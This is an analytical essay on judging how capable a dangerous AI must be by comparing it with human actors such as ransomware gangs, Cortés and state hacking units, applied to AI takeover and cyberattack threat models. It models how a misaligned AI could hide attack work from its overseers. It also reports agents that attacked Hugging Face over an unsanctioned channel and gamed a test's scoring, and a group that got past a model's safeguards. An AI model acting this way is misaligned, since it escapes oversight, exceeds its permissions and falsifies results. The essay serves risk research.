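# Human Actors as Benchmarks for How Capable a Dangerous AI Must Be

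## Judging a dangerous AI by what human actors have done

Researchers and officials who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) need a way to say how capable a system must be before it can do great harm. Many of them pick a human comparator, meaning a person, group or organisation whose achievement they use to illustrate the abilities an AI would need. They then reason from what those people did to what an AI could do.

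In May 2021 a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and sells them the key, broke into Colonial Pipeline's network, and the company shut down a pipeline that carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast. Analysts estimate that gangs of this class have about ten experienced hackers, who spend some months and up to a million dollars on an operation. These figures come from a level on a scale of attackers by RAND, an American research institute, and are not a count of this gang's members. The argument is that if ten such people can stop a pipeline, an AI that does their work is a strategic threat that defence ministries should plan for.

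People also apply this reasoning to takeover, a much larger harm in which AI systems gain lasting control over a state or the world against the will of the humans in it. The AIs in such scenarios are usually misaligned, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as tending to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of their developers, their users or society. Official documents more often use the wider term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to cover both humans passively ceding control and AI systems undermining it, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that most discussion of loss of control concerns takeover by capable, misaligned AIs.

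Besides capability, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two conditions for such an event. The AI must have a propensity to use its abilities against human control, and humans must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Comparisons with human actors help in judging capability and, to some extent, opportunity. They help little in judging propensity, because a gang's greed is not evidence of what an AI will tend to do.

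### From a feat to a threshold

Spelled out, the pipeline argument has five steps.

1. Choose an actor: here, the ransomware gang.
2. Describe the feat. "Stopped one company's pipeline" is a feat. "Is good at hacking" is not.
3. List what lay behind it. Some items are skills, such as finding a way in, moving through the network unnoticed and bargaining over the ransom. Others are things the gang simply had: money, servers, perhaps a country whose police left it alone.
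4. Ask, item by item, whether an AI has the same thing or something that does the same job.
5. State a capability threshold, a level of ability at which an AI counts as able to carry out the harm. For this case it might read: able to run an attack of this size from start to finish, over months, with no human supervising.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that the thresholds AI companies set for hacking typically aren't based on specific threat models, which are accounts of who would attack what, and how. Such a threshold may still be at the right level, but nobody can check it, because there is no feat to compare it with.

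### Skill and endowment

An actor's endowment is everything it has besides skill, such as a body, a legal identity, rank, money, allies and a home state. Human actors in history had both skill and endowment, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing about the Spanish conquest of Mexico for the research group AI Impacts, tried to separate the two with a thought experiment. He imagines Hernán Cortés finding 500 local warriors, giving them all his equipment, training them to use it expertly and leaving. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and infers that weapons cannot explain the Spanish victory. He guesses that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the Spaniards had learned from earlier conquests.

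But the 500 warriors would also have lacked Cortés's claim to speak for a large state across the sea. Kokotajlo himself allows that this claim may have been crucial in winning Cortés an audience. The experiment therefore removes a skill and an endowment at the same time, so we can't use it to determine which one mattered. An AI might well match Cortés's cunning, but no test of its reasoning will show whether anyone would receive it as an ambassador.

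The Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 raises the same difficulty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers it as a precedent for sudden AI takeover. The military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule, quickly and in a way that was hard to reverse. The paper suggests that a sufficiently autonomous and misaligned AI could orchestrate something similar through remote coordination. However, Chile's generals gave orders to soldiers who had a duty to obey. The hard part for an AI would surely be replacing that entire chain of command with remote coordination.

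Endowment can also favour the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a system's access (the resources and channels through which it can affect the world) from its permissions (the actions it has authority to take), and humans can grant both. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) imagine a defence ministry that installs an AI to manage military supplies and gives it the inventory databases, procurement tools and transport network from the first day. The AI doesn't need the skills to break into these systems, and Bollinger and colleagues judge that a compromise of this kind requires no capability that AI systems don't already have. They contrast it with an AI that escapes its developer and gathers money and computing power on its own, which requires much more capability. An AI therefore needs less ability to be dangerous when it has been given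 more access and permissions, so no single level of ability makes an AI dangerous.

### What the comparison is for

People put human comparators to three different uses, and a comparison that is sound for one of them may be worthless for another.

An existence proof needs only one case to refute the claim that something cannot happen. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521, which refutes the claim that a small force can never bring down an empire of millions. This holds only if the small force is described accurately. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Kokotajlo grants that the history proves nothing about AI and concludes only that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

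A measuring scale states an AI's ability in units of people, such as ten hackers or, in a phrase now common in the AI industry, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Here the past feat matters less than the unit. Suppose an AI does nine tenths of a ten-hacker gang's work and then stalls at a step where somebody has to show a passport. It is not worth nine hackers, and it may be worth none if nobody gets it past that step. Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* named one such step, identity checks at cloud computing companies, among the things that models could not reliably get through.

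A base rate is the share of all attempts of a kind that succeeded. It is the most informative of the three uses but needs by far the most evidence, because somebody has to count the failures, which chroniclers tend to leave out. Writers make base-rate claims without noticing. Kokotajlo anticipates the charge that he cherry-picked his conquerors, and replies that three of them came from one small region in one short period, and that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts for every few successes. His argument did not need this defence to serve as an existence proof. The reply is a claim about frequency, and to support it he would need a list of expeditions that includes the failures.

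### Enough, or indispensable

A sentence such as "an AI would have to be as good as a ransomware gang" can mean either that an AI matching the comparator could do what the comparator did (a sufficiency claim) or that an AI falling short of the comparator could not (a necessity claim). Supporting a sufficiency claim requires showing that the AI matches everything that contributed to the feat, including the comparator's endowment, and that the victims are as vulnerable now as they were then. Supporting a necessity claim requires ruling out every less demanding way to cause the same harm, so a single counterexample refutes it.

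For the pipeline, sufficiency looks plausible. The gang did its work through computers, and an AI with some money and some servers could do that work through the same computers. Necessity fares badly. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program by one graduate student, infected thousands of machines within 24 hours, roughly a tenth of all the computers then on the internet. The worm could not plan or reason at all. So computer disruption on a national scale has never required ten experienced hackers. (Nor would matching the worm be sufficient today. It spread through networks that were open by default, and the same program would now get nowhere.)

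A military coup requires someone to command the soldiers. An AI could plan as well as any general and still have no soldiers under its command, so skill at planning is not enough to carry out a coup.

The distinction matters most when somebody offers reassurance. A warning needs only a sufficiency claim, that this system can do what the gang did and that the gang did serious damage. Someone who says "Our model cannot yet match a criminal gang, so it cannot do a gang's damage" is making a necessity claim, and has to argue that there is no easier way to do that damage.

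### The reference class problem

Anyone who wants a base rate must first decide which attempts to count. These attempts form a reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to inform a judgement about it. Philosophers have known since the nineteenth century that choosing a reference class is awkward. John Venn considered the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen, fifty-year-old men and people with tuberculosis each have their own death rate, and nothing about Smith determines which rate to use.

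Philosophers used to treat this as a defect only in the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of every major rival have the same problem, including versions of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. He thought the versions that avoid it don't make clear why anyone should let probabilities guide action. His remedy was to treat conditional probability as basic. Smith has one probability of surviving given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and these don't conflict because there is no further fact about his "real" probability. Hájek conceded that this leaves the practical half of the problem unsolved, since Smith's insurer still has to decide which conditional probability to act on.

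Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they make predictions about many people. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for anyone who makes many such predictions at once, but that it remains unsolved for a single case. The problem therefore remains for predictions about a first AI takeover, which would be a single case.

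Estimates of the risk from a superhuman AI can vary more than a thousandfold depending on what one thinks AI resembles and how much weight one gives each resemblance. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected classes that the arrival of such an AI might belong to, including newly dominant species, earlier inventions and defective products. Depending on how he combined and interpreted them, the starting probability that the AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

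Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that catastrophes of this order have no usable reference class, so analysts must choose one by intuition. They concede that this is a matter of degree. For car accidents, they suggest, a different set of past data might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Greece's possible exit from the euro, an example they take from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, is harder to classify because it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Extinction by AI is harder still. They object to deriving a probability from past catastrophes, but accept that these can yield qualitative insights. Past cases can therefore still serve as an existence proof under their criticism, but can't supply a base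 rate for AI takeover.

### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued over how far to trust classes of similar past cases. Their dispute draws on experiments about small errands. In one, described in the LessWrong forum's entry *inside outside view*, students who pictured in detail how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Hanson concluded that forecasters of the far future should also look for a class of similar cases and distrust detailed visions.

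Yudkowsky replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a favourite from the many available classes and uses it to end the discussion. He also proposed a test: if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the speaker has only an analogy. One reader retorted that Yudkowsky was playing the game himself, because insisting that AI is best understood from its details, whatever happened in roughly similar cases, also puts AI in a class, and a convenient one. The retort has some force, since *Multitudinous outside views* makes much the same point about people who do use reference classes: forecasters who must choose a class by judgement are still relying on the judgement they hoped to avoid.

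Still, the test is useful for human comparators. An AI that attacked a pipeline company would face the same networks and defenders as the gangs do, and could use many of the same tools, so a record of gang attacks is at least a candidate for a reference class. But the conquests of Mexico and Peru resemble each other far more than either resembles anything an AI might do. They can show that an outcome is possible and suggest how it might happen, but they can't be used to estimate its probability.

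### Why people use human comparators anyway

Human actors serve as benchmarks mainly because nothing better is available. No AI has taken over a state, and there are few if any failed attempts to learn from. Nearly all the evidence about what it takes to seize a government, or to hide from one for years, comes from people who tried.

The other reason to use human actors as benchmarks is that they are familiar. A security official who hears that a model hacks like a ransomware gang can recall what such gangs have broken into and which defences stopped them. A benchmark score doesn't provide that information. Bollinger and colleagues profiled a rogue AI with the Diamond Model, a template that analysts of computer intrusions use to describe an adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims. One of their three reasons for choosing it was that practitioners already know it. Their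 interviewees also used human actors as a reference for detection, suggesting that one sign of an AI acting on its own would be the sophistication of a state applied to a trivial objective.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that using human actors as benchmarks has a drawback. Analysts built these templates for adversaries with human motives, working speeds and limits on attention and organisation. A rogue AI has no associates to trace and no ideology to help predict its next move, and it might gather in hours the resources that a human campaign takes weeks or months to collect.

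## State hacking units as a measure of hacking ability

The figures for the pipeline gang (ten hackers, some months, up to a million dollars) are those of the third level of RAND's five-level scale of operational capacity, which runs from a lone amateur (OC1) to a top state's highest-priority operation (OC5). Few human comparators for AI have such exact numbers. AI systems have also come closer to matching hackers than to matching conquerors or coup plotters, so by the end of 2026 there were real events to compare with the scale.

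### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint RAND's definitions in full. In shortened form they are:

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with | Example actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
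| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have access | World-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
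| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus state resources | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

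The levels rate operations, so the same people can appear at more than one level. For example, experienced hackers count as OC1 when they attack at random. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations anywhere reach OC5. RAND describes the operations at each level as comparable to or less capable than the stated team, so that team marks the level's upper limit.

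The steps between levels are uneven. Multiplying the number of people by the time they spend gives the hours of skilled human labour an operation takes. If everyone works 40 hours a week, "several months" means three and "years" means two, an operation takes at most about 5,000 hours at OC3, 200,000 at OC4 and 4 million at OC5. To move from OC3 to OC4, an AI would have to do about forty times as much work.

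RAND (2024) made the scale to help people decide how well to guard AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways someone might steal weights, and estimated how feasible each was for each level of attacker. It then defined five security levels, one for each attacker level.

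This purpose explains why OC3 puts a ten-person criminal gang in the same class as one disgruntled employee. The employee has much less skill and money but is already inside. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment. The grouping is sensible for choosing defences, but using it to rate an AI would confuse the AI's skill with the resources and access it was given. An AI could count as OC3 without being able to hack at all if a company had given it a senior researcher's access.

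The top of the scale is the hardest part to check. RAND's experts agreed much more about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The budgets can also mislead, because states reuse tools and access across operations, and a figure of $10 million for one operation leaves out what the state spent on them earlier. An AI with $10 million but no existing tools or access would have fewer resources than a state unit with the same budget.

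### Using the scale to rate an AI

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied the scale to AI systems. It described a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, which can run a hacking operation from start to finish without human supervision. A HACCA must at least match an OC3 operation. It needs the skill to attack well-defended networks over long periods and the ability to keep itself running by finding money and computers and avoiding shutdown.

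The institute gave two reasons for drawing the line at OC3. First, hacking at this level changes from opportunistic attacks to sustained campaigns that do serious damage, and the institute cites the Colonial Pipeline attack as an example. Second, operations of this size can achieve state goals, such as high-priority espionage or a foothold in another country's infrastructure. This makes defending against a HACCA a matter of national security and gives governments a reason to build one.

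Both reasons are about how much the actions of OC3 attackers have mattered. Neither shows that an AI's abilities change in kind at that level, and RAND describes its levels as thresholds along a continuum. OC3 is a reasonable point at which to start worrying, but an AI just below it could still do great harm.

The threshold has also changed from one account to another. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by the institute's researchers, sets the minimum at "roughly tens" of experienced hackers with at least a million dollars. This turns RAND's upper limit on the budget into a lower limit, and thirty hackers would mean three times the workload of ten. The article's example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people. By RAND's definitions,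 that breach looks more like OC4 than OC3.

In another respect, a HACCA has to do more than RAND's gang, which starts with major infrastructure already in place. An AI acting alone would have to obtain its own infrastructure, but one working for a criminal group or a state could leave that to its operators. A system might therefore be fairly harmless by itself but dangerous in their hands.

The institute also made what it called a naive extrapolation of when an AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert one month, or about 192 hours. It used this as a rough stand-in for a full HACCA. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a professional 6 hours 34 minutes. That length was doubling about every seven months, so it would reach one month after 4.9 more doublings, in late 2028. For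 hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had measured a length of 1 hour 20 minutes, doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would reach one month after 7.2 doublings, in the second quarter of 2030.

The one-month target depends on the large assumption that AIs can divide a campaign into pieces that each take a month or less, as human teams do. An OC3 operation of 5,000 hours is about 26 times as long as the target. With a six-month target, the dates become 2030 to early 2032.

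Reliability also matters, because some steps in an attack offer only one chance. GPT-5.2 could manage only 55-minute tasks if it had to succeed 80% of the time. But an attacker who can retry easily needs only occasional success. The institute acknowledged both points and added that the tests it relied on did not cover some abilities a HACCA would need, including coordinating among many agents and staying hidden for a long time.

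Progress on hacking has also sometimes been abrupt. Just Security cites results from Irregular, a security research firm, showing that the leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn.

### SolarWinds as a quantity of labour

Comparing an AI with a state unit requires knowing how much work the unit's operations take. States don't publish this information, so outsiders have to guess. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats* (2023) makes such a guess for SolarWinds, an espionage operation that investigators attribute to the Russian state. The attackers compromised a company whose software tens of thousands of organisations used. The US departments of Homeland Security, State, Commerce and the Treasury reported missing emails.

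The calculation is short: 200 people × 40 hours a week × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours.

All of these inputs are estimates rather than measurements. Technology executives whose companies the attackers had breached claimed at a US Senate hearing that "at least a thousand" engineers had taken part. The study assumes about 200 people instead, on the suspicion that the executives exaggerated, since a company looks less careless if a large group breached it. The operation lasted 14 months, from the first tests in October 2019 to its discovery in December 2020, but the study assumes that each person worked the equivalent of two months.

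Small changes to these guesses have large effects. A thousand engineers working for eight weeks would put in 320,000 hours. Two hundred people working for the whole 14 months, or about 60 weeks, would put in 480,000 hours, and a thousand people would put in 2.4 million over the same period. Measured against the workloads above, the author's figure falls between the ceilings for OC3 and OC4, while 2.4 million hours is a good part of the way to OC5. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show which level the operation belonged to.

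The author proposes a lower bound of 10,000 hours for attacks on high-value targets in general, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. A second argument for this bound is that one Chinese group reportedly used about 1,000 servers around the world, and the author's intuition is that building such a network would alone take at least 10,000 hours.

But 10,000 hours is a cautious guess, and the argument doesn't rule out a smaller effort. The institute's researchers put the pipeline attack, which hit critical infrastructure, at OC3. It may have taken less than 10,000 hours, since ten hackers would have to work full time for about six months to reach that total. It would therefore be unsafe to conclude from this number that an AI that cannot do 10,000 hours of work cannot mount such an attack.

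A count of labour hours also leaves out waiting time. SolarWinds' customers downloaded the compromised software in the spring of 2020, and nobody discovered it until December. During those months the attackers had to remain unnoticed inside other people's networks, which takes a different ability from doing a lot of work. The author wanted the workload figure to estimate how long a given number of fast AI copies would need, but their speed would not shorten the wait.

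### What AI systems have already done

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack roughly thirty targets around the world. According to Just Security, the group got past the model's safeguards, built software to direct the model and automated 80 to 90% of the operation. It was the first known large campaign that an AI mostly planned and carried out.

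State sponsorship suggests a group at or near OC4, but doing most of the group's work did not put the AI at that level. People decided to mount the campaign, prepared the tools and did the remaining tenth or fifth of the work. If that remainder included steps only people could do, the AI's share is weak evidence of what it could do alone. It is better evidence that AI can supply labour that state units are short of. In an analysis cited by Just Security, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment found that Russia's hacking in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the initial technical resources ran out.

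In AISI's December 2026 test, no human helped the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its design had gone through a security review, and it contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI considers it the hardest such network it has built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

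GPT-6.2 Astra made twelve attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An OC3 gang may spend up to $1 million on an operation, which would buy 20,000 runs at that price, or 2,000 if a typical run cost ten times as much. RAND's feasibility scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher with many attempts.

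The test conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. AISI had noted similar gaps in earlier test networks, which lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. A gang that wants to stay in a company's network for months can't work as fast or as noisily as an attacker can when nobody responds to alarms.

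So the test supports a sufficiency claim about one part of OC3, the skill to get through a well-designed network that nobody is watching. That was enough to worry the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on harder challenges, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. This is consistent with the model falling short of OC5, the level at which RAND assumes expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, although Irregular's top grade may not correspond to RAND's.

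The model also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which is odd. RAND defines its levels as cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. This is a fair simplification for human organisations, which can usually find somebody to do the easier work. But an AI may do well on some hard tasks and fail at easier ones, in which case no single level describes it.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows another side of the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face's real systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack of several days that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary under the same title that about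 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. The agents worked for days to get the test's scoring system to accept cheating.

This was an OC5 operation by headcount but closer to OC1 by duration, so neither label is much use. The incident is informative mainly because the target was a real company and many agents cooperated for days without a human organising them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had identified this kind of coordination as one of the abilities missing from existing tests. But the agents were running in OpenAI's own test, so they did not first have to find computers to run on or money to pay for them, as a HACCA acting alone would.

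### Spies, suppliers and patience

Many of the abilities that separate OC4 and OC5 from OC3 played no visible part in these events. RAND's OC4 has 100 people, ten times as many as OC3, and some of them gather intelligence from people or carry out physical operations under a state's legal cover. Several of RAND's 38 routes involve recruiting or coercing an employee, getting someone hired, or entering a building. In a 2026 RAND study of how developers could protect their research ideas, the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. Nothing in the AISI test or at Hugging Face shows that an AI could run a human agent.

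The difficulty of attacking through a supplier depends partly on whether the target is software or hardware. A state carried out the SolarWinds attack, but the experts in the 2026 RAND study rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible at every level, because so much AI development relies on open-source components that anyone can contribute to. They thought tampering with hardware was much harder for attackers at OC1 and OC2, since it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. An AI with only a network connection also lacks these, however well it writes code.

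Patience is the least tested ability. The quickest run on Zero Energy took an afternoon, and the Hugging Face incident lasted a week. OC5 operations last years, and the attackers must keep their access while the target changes its software, replaces its staff and looks for intruders. A short test can't show whether an AI would stay hidden, or even stick to the same plan, for that long.

For these reasons nobody can yet say that an AI matches a state hacking unit. But an AI without spies or a home state might still be able to do what such a unit does. RAND judged only eight of its 38 routes to be infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for those at OC4 or OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that different routes can independently lead to a breach, so closing one leaves the others open. Even if an AI can't bribe a company's staff, the company still has to show that the AI couldn't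 get in through its software.

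## Converting a human team's work into AI copies and speed

A workload in hours, such as the 64,000 estimated for SolarWinds, doesn't show by itself what an AI would need. Somebody also has to estimate how quickly AIs could get through those hours. The study behind that estimate, *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, gives a formula:

T = W / (N × V × F)

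T is the time the operation takes, and W is the workload in hours of skilled human labour. N, the copy count, is the number of instances of the AI running at once. V, the speed factor, is how many times faster than a human each copy works. F is the share of the AI's actions that go into the operation. In the study's scenario, a misaligned AI spends most of its time on its assigned work so that its overseers notice nothing, and carries out the attack in the remaining time.

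The study's lower bound for an attack on a high-value target is 10,000 hours. A hundred copies, each working five times as fast as a person and giving 1% of its actions to the attack, would need 10,000 / (100 × 5 × 0.01) = 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks of working day and night. A person on a 40-hour week would take 50 weeks to work 2,000 hours, so working continuously cuts the calendar time by a further factor of about four, which V does not include.

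The first row of the study's table of examples wrongly gives 100 hours for ten copies at ten times human speed, with F again at 1%. The formula gives 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The author seems to have left out F, since 100 hours would be right for an AI that did nothing but attack. The study counts an attack as feasible if it takes between 1 and 100 days, so the correction makes this example infeasible.

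F can matter more than the other two factors. In one of the study's hypothetical cases, an AI in training could run ten copies at five times human speed but would risk only one hostile action in a thousand, so the attack would take 23 years. An AI that had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control could raise F to 1. The hundred copies in the earlier example would then finish in 20 hours instead of 12 weeks, without being any more skilled.

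### Unequal hours and uneven skills

The formula treats all hours of labour as interchangeable. A reader of the study objected that human workers vary enormously, and that a badly chosen team can spend 10,000 hours and accomplish little. The author agreed, guessing that an outstanding team might need a few thousand hours for an attack that would take a weak team hundreds of thousands. W therefore depends on the team as well as the attack, and an analyst who takes W from one group's operation could be wrong by a factor of a hundred even before choosing N or V.

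The study also assumes that each copy has roughly a human's spread of skills, which allows a single V to cover every task. Real AIs are much faster than people at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose an AI does 9,900 of the 10,000 hours of human work at 100 times human speed and the other 100 at a tenth of human speed. The first part takes it 99 hours and the second takes 1,000. If it can't do the second part at all, no number of copies can finish the work.

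Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) compares working with current models to wading in a pond where the ground suddenly drops away. A model is a great help up to a certain point and no help beyond it, although that point keeps moving further out.

Another mismatch is that the study counts the hours of skilled hackers but imagines an AI with ordinary human abilities. The author answers that enough ordinary people could replace one skilled hacker. That may be true of routine work, but a thousand people who don't understand a piece of software won't necessarily find the flaw that one specialist would.

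### Work that cannot be hurried

Part of an operation takes the same time however many copies work on it and however fast they think. If s is that part's share of the workload, and the AI devotes itself entirely to the operation (F = 1), then:

T = W × (s + (1 − s) / (N × V))

Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. With s at 5%, a hundred copies at five times human speed need 519 hours for the 10,000-hour attack, instead of 20. More copies or more speed can save at most 19 of those hours, so the attack takes at least 500 hours, or about three weeks, even with the millions of copies assumed in some comparisons.

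Most of s is time spent waiting. Somebody at the target has to open an email or install the update that carries the malicious code, and a company that receives a ransom demand needs time to decide whether to pay. Hardware has to be delivered, and cells in a laboratory take time to grow. An attacker who wants to strike while the defenders are busy elsewhere has to wait until they are. Labour hours don't include waiting, so an analyst has to add any wait during which nobody works.

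Waiting for other people can take a long time. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the software flaws its models have found. By 2 November 2026 there were 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and the people who maintain the software had patched 629. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that the bottleneck is the human capacity to sort, report and repair such bugs. But these delays mostly affect defenders. An attacker with the same list could try out the flaws and would have no reason to wait for a patch, so s can be much smaller for attack than for defence.

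The limit also constrains an AI less than it appears to. An AI with enough copies could start a hundred attacks at once and wait on all of them together, so waiting delays each attack without reducing how many succeed. The value of s also depends on the plan. If a human team waited six months for a supplier's update, an AI that found a direct way in would skip the wait.

Other work can be hurried but not divided, because each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 hours is like this, in addition to the 5% that cannot be hurried. The hundred copies now need 500 + 2,000/5 + 7,500/500 = 915 hours. Doubling the number of copies would save less than 8 hours, while doubling their speed would save more than 200. The original formula multiplies N by V, so it assumes that doubling either one has the same effect, which is true only for work that can be divided among the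 copies.

### How much extra copies help

Researchers have begun to measure which kinds of work can be divided among AI agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate pieces, a team under a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. In a planning game where every step constrains the next, every type of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%.

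Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, whereas a team has to condense that knowledge into messages and loses some of it. Teams also tended not to help on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Agents that worked separately and unchecked amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a coordinator who checked their work.

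These experiments divided a fixed amount of computing power, whereas in the formula each new copy adds its own. They show that splitting up work can reduce performance, but not that a hundred copies with a hundred times the computing power would achieve less than one copy.

Other results also suggest that adding copies does not add capability one for one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, in which the gains over a single agent were often minimal. Agents worked from conflicting assumptions, failed to share what they knew or stopped too early. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency did not rise in proportion to the number of agents, and that more structured coordination kept the overhead down. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book about why adding programmers to a late project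 makes it later. Communication can grow much faster than the team, since ten people who all talk to each other form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

Better organisation can make a large difference to what AI copies achieve together. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of agents did this work, which a mathematician had a five-year grant to do. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) explains that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and repeated each other's work. They succeeded on a platform that broke the theorem into small tasks and kept a map of the dependencies.

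Human teams need managers to organise their work, and a headcount seldom shows how good those managers were. AIs may be able to organise themselves to some extent, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### What copies share

A state unit that wants a hundred more hackers has to find, vet and train them, which can take years. Anyone with enough computing power can start a hundred more copies of an AI in minutes, and can copy whichever version works best. Each copy starts with everything the model learned in training. Copies can share what they discover during an operation only through messages or a common memory, but this is still quicker than briefing a hundred people.

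The copies also share their blind spots. Suppose a copy overlooks a vital flaw half the time. Ten copies will all miss it about once in a thousand operations if their errors are independent. But if the errors come from a gap in their shared training, all the copies will miss it together half the time, however many there are.

Real copies probably fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) contains an example of each. One project tried to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The first runs gave up, reasoning that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. A researcher then told Claude that the models weren't trying because they thought the task was impossible. Claude reorganised the search and, after more prodding, found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous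 best. Extra copies with the same belief might have kept giving up.

The other project attacked a scheme called HAWK. Two copies looked into the same idea. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work, and the idea became the key to the attack. Copies of one model can therefore disagree usefully, at least when they have explored different lines of thought. Two episodes are too few to show how often copies fail together.

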